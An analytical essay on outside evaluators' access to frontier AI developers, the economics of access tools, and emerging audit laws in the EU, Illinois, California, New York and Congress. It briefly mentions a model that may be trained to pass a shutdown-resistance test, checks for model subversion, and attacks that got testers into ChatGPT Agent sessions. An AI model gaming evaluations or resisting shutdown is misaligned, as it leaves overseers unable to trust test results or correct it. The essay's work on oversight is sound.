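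METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed that outside researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones (whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than this proposal, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment. METR can't learn from a single training run whether a problem also exists in OpenAI's other models or in the agents its staff already use, though one run could be the right place to look first, particularly if it is the largest.

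### The developers' reasons and the critics' reply

Developers have some reasons to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI has written that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". Outside testing can also help a company find flaws before attackers exploit them. In 2025, US government testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. Combining these with another kind of attack let the testers into a user's session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

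Deeper access has drawbacks for developers. OpenAI's terms with Apollo allow it to withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Reuters, in the report carried by CNA, said AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Embedded evaluators also take up the time of the staff who understand the systems, often when those staff are busiest. OpenAI's employees had to answer Wijk and colleagues' questions and collect data for them while still conducting their own investigation.

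In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

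The critics' most important objection is to what the assessments leave out. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes. Assessors may also need training records to interpret a good test score. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. Only someone who can see the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test, according to TecnoAndroid. Apollo may be able to make this kind of check on subversion because its agreement includes training data, but how thoroughly depends on which data OpenAI considers relevant.

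### How far do missing tools explain the limits?

Better tools would have helped in some cases. The monitoring reviewers had to be escorted and use OpenAI's devices because nobody had a remote environment that OpenAI trusted enough for such sensitive code. The Hugging Face investigators needed more reliable software for analysing transcripts, and more time would have only partly made up for the lack of it. Where OpenAI withholds something because sharing it is technically infeasible, engineering might make sharing possible.

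The best example of a tool that made access easier is the enclave Google tried with Gemini, which hid the evaluators' prompts from Google. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind staff who expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The secure computation for one confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute. The enclave keeps test questions secret, but it doesn't help an evaluator find out why employees ignored a warning.

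The limits that critics object to most have little to do with tools. OpenAI doesn't need new technology to let Apollo speak to an employee who isn't on the list, extend an assessment from six weeks to 20, let METR examine a second training run or give outsiders Slack accounts. It has legitimate reasons to keep them out of parts of Slack, where staff may discuss customers, colleagues' private affairs and unrelated research. A search tool limited to safety matters could help keep those discussions private, but so could opening only the relevant channels.

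The contrast with Anthropic is stronger evidence. Within about a month, two companies with similar technology, secrets and fear of leaks made agreements with the same evaluator. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to METR and gave up the right to block publication, while OpenAI confined METR to one training run, with another assessment still under negotiation. Since both companies had the same tools available, most of the difference must come from what each was willing to accept. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's lawyers advised caution because the company had just had a serious security incident and was facing a lawsuit. Anthropic's arrangement is also known mainly from its announced terms, and it may be less open in practice than they suggest.

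Fear of losing intellectual property explains less about OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff than it seems to. OpenAI is giving assessors source code, training data and unreleased models, which a competitor would probably value more than most of those conversations. The rules aren't necessarily an attempt to hide embarrassing facts, since it is harder to control what people say than to control access to code, but they would have that effect.

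OpenAI is not especially secretive by industry standards. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it first for risk assessment among the companies covered, partly because of its work with a range of outside testers. The same index gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore probably given outsiders more access than most companies would without a legal duty.

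Even Anthropic's terms leave a problem of scale. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. A developer that gives access voluntarily can also decline to renew it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that this would change only if the law required outside evaluation and set rules on how extensive it must be.

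## Why might companies supply too few of these tools?

Even if a developer agrees to let evaluators in, it still needs a tool for giving them access, and nobody will build one unless someone pays. Economists call it a market failure when buyers and sellers, acting in their own interest, produce less of something than its benefits would justify. Access tools could suffer from several market failures at once, each with a different cause, so a measure that fixes one may not fix the others.

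### Benefits for people who don't pay

Suppose an evaluator finds, before release, that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the developer fixes the problem. The developer avoids a scandal and perhaps a lawsuit, but most of the benefit goes to people who would have caught the virus. Few of them are the developer's customers, and none has any way to pay for the test. Their benefit is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The developer counts only its own share of the benefit when it decides what an access tool is worth.

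*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives more ordinary examples. If a company's AI agent acts on tampered information, the other party to a deal may bear the loss. A person whom a model profiles wrongly is the one harmed, and may never learn why. The paper argues that when such harms are large and hard to observe, disclosure alone won't give companies enough reason to prevent them, and that liability rules must provide that reason.

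A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would, in principle, value a test at its full worth. Lawsuits can sometimes make companies pay, even when the victim isn't a customer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries defamed it. But lawsuits only work if the victim can identify the cause and the company can afford the damages. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites an insurance industry estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, which would bankrupt most companies long before they had compensated everyone.

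### OpenSSL and the problem of shared software

Much of an access tool is software, which is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy. If the supplier gives it away, every developer and evaluator can use it, and each has a reason to wait for somebody else to fund it. Economists call this a *public good* because many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. A supplier could charge for a licence instead, but both sides in a test have to trust the software between them, and the simplest way to earn that trust is to publish the code. Attestable, the start-up that sells proofs, has not published its code.

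The best-known example of underfunded shared software is OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers remotely read passwords and private keys, became public in April 2014. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of the popular sites that used this type of encryption. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices in 2014.

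The project had no full-time developers, no policy for handling security flaws and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, worked out that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time each year for a project with more than half a million lines of code.

Steve Marquess, who managed the foundation's money, wrote in a post quoted in *economics of free software* (2014) that it also sold support contracts and consulting, but never took in more than $1 million a year. So companies paid for help with their own problems, but almost nobody paid to maintain the code they shared. Marquess told LinuxInsider that commercial vendors all over the world had used OpenSSL heavily. After the news of Heartbleed broke, the foundation raised $9,000 in donations, according to eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent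 the Next Heartbleed?*. Marquess thought that even if donations continued at that rate permanently, they would be nowhere near enough.

The Linux Foundation then started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. Donations paid for two more developers. A column reposted on LXer reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several others agreed to give $300,000 each over three years. For companies of that size, $100,000 a year is trivial, so the expense can't have been what stopped them from giving earlier.

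The number of changes to the code each month roughly tripled, and between 2014 and 2016 developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, people had reported about four vulnerabilities a year, which Walden takes as a sign that few were looking for them. His figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because worldwide attention and many new volunteers arrived at the same time.

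OpenSSL is evidence both for and against public funding. Companies neglected software they depended on, even though a failure would hurt them directly. Once it had failed, though, they paid for repairs without a government making them. I would expect access tools to fare worse on both counts, since

 much of their benefit goes to outsiders and their failures are harder to see. Heartbleed was a visible flaw in one program. If a poor tool causes an evaluator to miss a dangerous capability, nobody may ever trace the harm back to it.

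Access tools also need ongoing maintenance because developers keep changing the systems the tools connect to. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a framework for outside assessments, urges makers of such tools to treat maintenance as a continuing responsibility rather than a one-time design task.

### A handful of buyers, each with its own systems

Only a handful of developers might buy a tool for testing closed frontier models, whereas thousands of companies might have paid for OpenSSL. Losing one developer's business could ruin the supplier, so each developer can push the price down towards the cost of supplying one more copy, which for software is close to zero. At that price, the supplier covers its running costs but never recovers what it spent on writing the tool.

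The buyer can also credibly threaten to build the tool itself if it has thousands of engineers, and Google already owned the cloud service on which it ran the enclave test of Gemini. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators typically work under custom, confidential contracts, which further weakens a supplier's bargaining position because it can't easily point to what the buyer's rivals have agreed to.

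Evaluators could also buy these tools, and better tools might give them more money to spend. Beers and Toner suggest that enclaves could help auditors operate as private businesses, because test questions that stay secret are intellectual property. An auditor could charge five developers for the same questions instead of writing new ones each time, but would still need each developer's permission to run them.

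Suppliers also face a problem when they have to adapt a tool to one developer's systems. Suppose the adaptation costs $3 million and the developer has informally promised to pay $3.5 million. The work is useless to anyone else, so once the supplier has spent the money, the developer can offer only $1 million, and the supplier is better off accepting than getting nothing. Economists call this *hold-up*, and a supplier that expects it won't start the work.

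This can happen even if the developer acts in good faith. It might replace its internal software, or end the project after a security scare. A contract with payment in advance would protect the supplier, but it is hard to write one for a tool whose final form nobody knows yet, and the developer will want to keep the right to cut off access in an emergency. Commercial buyers usually solve this problem by doing the work in-house, but in this market that would give the company being tested control of the testing tools.

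### Tests that look alike from outside

Thorough and careless tests can both find no dangerous capability, and most people reading the report can't tell which kind was done. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay what it is worth.

In an invented example, a thorough test costs $500,000 to carry out and is worth $800,000 to a customer who knows it is thorough, while a shallow test costs $100,000 and is worth $150,000. If customers can't tell the two apart and think each is equally likely, they will pay at most the average value, $475,000. That is less than the thorough test costs, so evaluators stop offering it. Once customers realise that only shallow tests remain, the price falls to $150,000, and nobody in this market has a reason to buy a tool for deeper access.

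Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem among developers. A less cautious developer can spend less on safety than a responsible one and still make much the same claims. They think credible audits would fix this by making the difference visible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an audit is a useful signal because it is costly to fake. But this holds only if customers can tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one, since a developer with poor safeguards can easily afford a lenient audit.

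*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on similar problems with businesses that certify quality in other industries. Garages that inspect cars' exhaust emissions can win customers by gaining a reputation for easy passes, so many local authorities send anonymous testers to check the inspectors. Competition between certifiers doesn't reliably help, because a seller can go to several and publish only the best result. The published ratings will then be too favourable even if every certifier is honest.

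### The sums for an invented tool

An invented example shows how some of these failures interact. A tool costs $12 million to build. Five developers would each gain $2 million from it, for instance by finding flaws earlier. The tests would also prevent $30 million of harm to outsiders.

If every developer pays the full $2 million, the supplier earns $10 million, which is less than the $12 million cost, so it never builds the tool. Society misses out on $40 million of benefits, a net loss of $28 million. If the outsiders are 30 million people who gain a dollar each, seven cents from each of them would cover the $2 million shortfall. But nobody can collect that money, and each person would rather let the others pay.

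Now suppose a law requires developers to have outside tests, and the tool becomes worth $4 million to each of them because it helps them avoid penalties. Revenue rises to $20 million and the supplier makes an $8 million profit. The gain to society is still $28 million, because avoiding a penalty benefits only the developer.

This assumes that one version of the tool works for every developer. If adapting it costs $3 million per developer, the total cost rises to $27 million and the project fails again, even with the law. A common interface (an agreed way for outside tools to connect to developers' systems) might cut the adaptation cost to $1 million per developer and the total to $17 million, which revenue would cover. With the interface but no legal duty, revenue falls back to $10 million, and the supplier needs a $7 million grant.

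| Situation | Cost | Most that developers would pay | Supplier's profit or loss | Net gain to society if built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, no adaptation needed | $12m | $10m | –$2m | $28m |
| Duty, no adaptation needed | $12m | $20m | +$8m | $28m |
| Duty, separate adaptation | $27m | $20m | –$7m | $13m |
| Duty and common interface | $17m | $20m | +$3m | $23m |
| Common interface, no duty | $17m | $10m | –$7m | $23m |

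Even in the profitable case with adaptation, the supplier could easily lose its profit. If one developer refuses to buy, the other four pay $16 million and the cost falls to $16 million, so the supplier makes nothing. If all five buy but bargain the average price below $3.4 million, the supplier loses money. Each developer also has a reason to let the others fund the tool. If four developers split the $12 million and paid for their own adaptation, each would spend $4 million, exactly what the tool is worth to it, while the fifth could adapt the published code for $1 million.

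The outsiders' $30 million is the hardest figure to estimate in practice, but the case for the grant doesn't require an exact estimate. With the common interface, the tool is worth building as long as outsiders gain more than $7 million. Whether developers use the tool matters more. If the benefits are spread evenly across the five developers, each one that takes part adds $8 million in benefits to itself and outsiders combined. With two developers taking part, the tool yields $16 million and costs $14 million. With only one, it yields $8 million and costs $13 million, so the grant would be wasted.

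### When silence looks bad

Some shortages come from a lack of qualified people rather than from market failure. *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), published by NTIA, the US federal agency for telecommunications and information policy, reports that people who commented on a government inquiry complained of too few qualified evaluators. Anthropic told the agency that people skilled in red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws, worked inside private AI labs. A market can correct such a shortage if employers pay evaluators more and train new ones.

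There is also a well-known argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981, that companies should want outsiders to test them. In a simple example, five developers have models that deserve safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers don't know which is which, so they assume the average, 60, for any developer that says nothing. The developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing their scores. Customers then know that the silent ones average 40, which gives the developer with 60 a reason to publish. The last two average 30, so the one with 40 publishes as well. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

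Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI, developers would compete to have credible tests and would pay for the tools needed. The state would only have to punish lying. Dranove and Jin list eight conditions for unravelling, and AI testing fits most of them poorly.

| Condition | How well it fits AI testing |
|---|---|
| Quality lies on a single, clear scale | Poorly: a model may resist misuse but leak private data |
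| Sellers know their own quality, and buyers don't | Partly: developers may not know what a model can do until someone tests it |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Poorly: it takes tools and staff time, and may expose secrets |
| Competitors don't act strategically towards one another | Poorly: a few developers watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Doubtful where the improvement protects outsiders |
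| Buyers all want the same thing | Poorly: a bank and a student have different needs |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful, on the evidence of experiments |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Poorly for severe risks, which are hard to measure |

The cost condition matters for access tools. Other theorists showed that when disclosure is expensive, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, and buyers can't distinguish among the rest. Cheaper tools would lower that threshold. One of these theorists, Boyan Jovanovic, also showed that if cost is the only thing stopping sellers, forcing them to disclose wastes money. This counts against requiring tests whose results matter only to customers, but not against requiring tests that would also benefit outsiders. Other work reviewed by Dranove and Jin suggests that a duty to publish every finding may lead companies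 to look less hard for bad news.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence. The first player saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, the second player should treat silence as a sign of the lowest possible number.

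In practice, the players with secret numbers revealed the good ones and hid the bad ones, and many of those guessing weren't suspicious enough. In a VoxEU column, the researchers explain that guesses improved and disclosure increased when they told players how often others had stayed silent at each number. Repeated feedback also helped. A company buying AI software may be warier than a volunteer in a laboratory, and it gets plenty of feedback about everyday errors but hardly any about rare catastrophes.

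*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose, is the closest thing to a test of the theory on AI companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit reports and many disclosed things they had never published. In 2025 it fell to about 41. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had changed many indicators and added less open companies. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

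Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Their disclosure falls short of the full disclosure that unravelling would produce. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which readers need to know to judge the scores.

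The index measures disclosure in general, not access for evaluators. On access, events in 2026 fit the theory slightly better. When Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI quickly promised the same, as a company would if it feared looking worse than Anthropic. But the agreements OpenAI signed in November were narrower than its promise, so the pressure seems to have affected what OpenAI announced more than the access it gave.

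### Business customers and insurers

Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. The top three in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM scored 95. This suggests that corporate buyers ask for disclosure and reward it, although companies that prepared their own reports also scored higher, so part of the difference may reflect the effort put into reporting. None of the three is among the Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored, and Amazon, which they also class as business-focused, was in the middle group.

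Brundage and colleagues expect business demand for audits to grow because a shared audit is cheaper than having every customer investigate a model for itself. An audit could also help a customer show later that it had taken reasonable care. These are good reasons for businesses to pay for evidence about errors, security and data protection. But a bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that wouldn't help someone make a virus.

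Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay when something goes wrong. They have also created a testing industry before. In 1894, American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories, which gave makers of safe products a way to stand out.

A few insurers now test AI. Armilla, a specialist firm, checks models for vulnerabilities before covering them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications. Munich Re insures both companies that design models and companies that use them. Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032.

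Many other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes new standard clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An insurer that excludes AI claims has no use for tests of AI systems. But its former customers may look for specialist cover, and the insurers who sell it will want evidence of how risky those customers' AI systems are.

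According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is currently in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers that haven't priced a risk are unlikely to pay anyone to measure it. As Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it has a product to sell. PYMNTS notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also helped write the report.

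Insurers may also want better tests than they can get. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has found that benchmark-based evaluations fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. This suggests there may be demand for deeper access, but nobody has yet ordered a tool to provide it.

Insurers are least able to cover the largest risks. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but would struggle if a fault in a widely used model led to thousands of claims at once. AIUC thinks cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. A policy that pays at most $5 billion would cover a twentieth of the $100 billion catastrophe in AIUC's estimate, and its insurer would have no financial reason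 to care about losses above the limit. Brundage and colleagues also see more scope for insuring the everyday risks of using AI than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

### Developers acting together

Developers could also share the cost of a tool, as OpenSSL's corporate users eventually did. Because there are only a few developers, it would be easier to notice which ones hadn't paid. They could agree on a common interface without waiting for a government, and a supplier they owned jointly would be less vulnerable to any one of them.

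In the invented case, a consortium of all five developers would cut the cost from $27 million to $17 million. But without a legal duty, the tool is still worth only $10 million to them together. Cooperation solves free-riding and hold-up, but the calculation still leaves out the outsiders' $30 million. Each member would have to value the tool at $3.4 million to cover the cost.

AI companies might supply more of these tools if they worried enough about each other's accidents. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of how one failure can set back an entire industry, including its safer companies. Dranove and Jin give examples of industries that set up their own certifiers to protect a shared reputation, such as the body that accredits American hospitals. They add that these schemes can keep out new competitors. An AI consortium might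 also be tempted to choose tests that all its members already pass.

Cooperation between AI developers has so far produced more guidance than tools. The Frontier Model Forum has published initial best practices for outside assessment, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Those tests show that rivals can arrange access when both want it, but they are a poor substitute for independent evaluators, because each company knows that the company it is testing will soon write about its models in return.

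A consortium also can't compel anyone to join, and Brundage and colleagues worry most about the companies that stay away. Some developers don't focus on business customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, doesn't prioritise releasing products at all, so it has few buyers to reassure. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and in a young industry where profits may be years off, customers' disapproval may come too late to matter. Brundage and colleagues therefore see a legal duty as a hedge against weak market pressure, but warn that it could burden developers without making anyone safer. Several of them, including AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, but the companies they worry about do exist, and insurers and business customers have little influence over them.

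## Do legal duties create a market for access tools?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun writing such duties into law. A law that requires audits will create some demand for auditors, but demand for access tools is harder to create. A developer will pay for a tool only if it makes compliance cheaper or safer than other ways of complying, and most of these laws allow many.

### Audits, access and inspection

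A *duty to be audited* requires a developer to hire an outsider to check whether it meets stated criteria. The developer must show the auditor whatever the check requires, which may be only documents and interviews. A *duty to give access* requires the developer to let outsiders investigate their own questions, sometimes including people it would not have chosen. A *power to inspect* belongs to the state and does not affect a developer's systems until officials use it.

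Suppose a developer promises in its published safety policy to test every model for biological risks. An auditor can confirm from internal records that the developer ran the tests. A researcher with a right of access might want to repeat them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which would require a research API, an enclave or a desk at the developer's office. A government inspector might also want to repeat the tests, but perhaps only once every few years, which would bring a supplier of tools very little revenue.

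### Europe: a power and a promise

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model if the developer's paperwork leaves doubt about compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other suitable technical means. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

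This comes closer to specifying a tool than most of the American laws do. But an ordinary customer API and a research API with full white-box functions both fit the description. The article also has no rule on who pays to build anything better.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A developer does not have to do this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

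After release, signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. They can choose to do this through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so a developer that already has office space and a locked-down laptop does not need to buy anything.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it complied with the Act.

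The thresholds closely track those of California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so the Illinois audits will probably involve a handful of companies.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). It can pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also follow the developer's security protocols. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer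 must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

California took a different approach in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

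As described here, neither bill requires a frontier developer to commission an audit. A California Legislature analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1405 defines a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires, and SB 53 doesn't require one. California has therefore regulated auditors without requiring their largest potential customers to hire them. The regulation could still help if insurers or business customers begin to ask for audits, since they would know which auditors had registered.

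New York's RAISE Act requires safety plans and incident reports but no outside audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Akerman noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan.

### The federal bill

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would impose two separate audit duties.

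The first would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. They would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework, starting within a year of the bill becoming law. The auditor would have timely access to materials, records, staff and systems, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying.

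The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether its precautions are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also assess models the developer uses only internally.

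The verifier's right of access is also stronger. The developer would have to hand over unredacted material on request, and could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential information. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system did not have this right of access.

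| Law or bill | Kind of duty | Who and from when | Depth of access | Who pays | Tool specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Power to inspect | General-purpose models; enforcement since August 2026 | The model, including source code | No rule in the article | An API or other suitable means |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitment to outside tests and access | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | "Adequate"; after release, includes written reasoning and a version with few safeguards | The developer gives access free after release | API, visits or the developer's hardware, at its choice |
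| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to be audited | Large frontier developers; January 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary assessments; registry of auditors | SB 813 from January 2027 | No duty on developers | No duty to buy | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports only | January 2027 | No duty | – | None |
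| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Duty to be audited | Large developers; within a year of enactment | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer | None; the developer may insist on visits |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Duty to be audited continuously | Very large developers; a year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence | The same, unredacted and on request | Developer | None; verifiers propose their own |

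The FRONTIER Act had not moved beyond referral to committee by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers. This clause is aimed at laws such as Illinois's, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so the bill could replace the only state audit duty before anyone has carried out an audit under it.

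Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

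A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to be reintroduced in the next one. Anthropic has given members of Congress a rival draft that would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Another rival, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, is closer to a power to inspect. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

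None of this is likely to become law quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate at a Washington panel on 1 December both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also calls the timing uncertain, because the Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House.

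### Would a developer need a tool to comply?

In the hypothetical case about an access tool's finances, a legal duty doubled what each developer would pay for the tool, because the tool helped the developer avoid penalties. That assumption holds for only some of these duties.

The argument that legal duties create a market for access tools fails most clearly for audits of whether a company followed its own safety framework. The first tier of the FRONTIER Act requires these audits, and they make up much of the audit in Illinois. Most of the evidence is in records, and the audit can be no more demanding than the framework, so a developer that promised little is easy to audit. If a developer promised outside white-box tests, it would have to show that they took place, but the auditor could check that from the test reports without examining the model's internals herself.

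The second tier is harder to verify because the verifier must judge whether precautions are adequate. That requires knowing what the model can do, and the developer's account of its own tests may not be enough. Probes, fine-tuning and private test questions help the verifier find out.

A very large developer that refused to give a verifier access would face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the refusal continued, so refusing one request for 30 days could cost $30 million. A tool would cost much less. But the developer could also avoid the fine by putting the verifier in a guarded room with a company laptop, so the penalty gives it a reason to provide access but not to choose any particular way of doing so.

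The frequency of tests may therefore matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervised visit costs a developer $400,000 in staff time and security, and that a $3 million tool lets it run the same test remotely for $100,000. The tool saves $300,000 per test, so it pays for itself after ten tests. That takes ten years with one audit a year, by which time the software will probably be obsolete. It takes five years with two audits a year, and less than a year with one a month. A duty of continuous assessment could give developers a good reason to build remote access, which a yearly audit alone does not.

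Verifiers might also create demand, because the risk of losing their licences under the FRONTIER Act would give them some reason to insist on good tools. To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit a plan listing its benchmarks, technologies and methods, and explain how they would keep pace with the models. The government would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke it if a model the verifier had passed turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

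The same bill weakens that incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that skipped an expensive test and missed a danger could lose its licence but would rarely have to pay damages. Without this protection, a small firm might never enter the business for fear of being liable for a disaster. But with it, the quality of the tests would depend heavily on how strictly officials supervised the licences.

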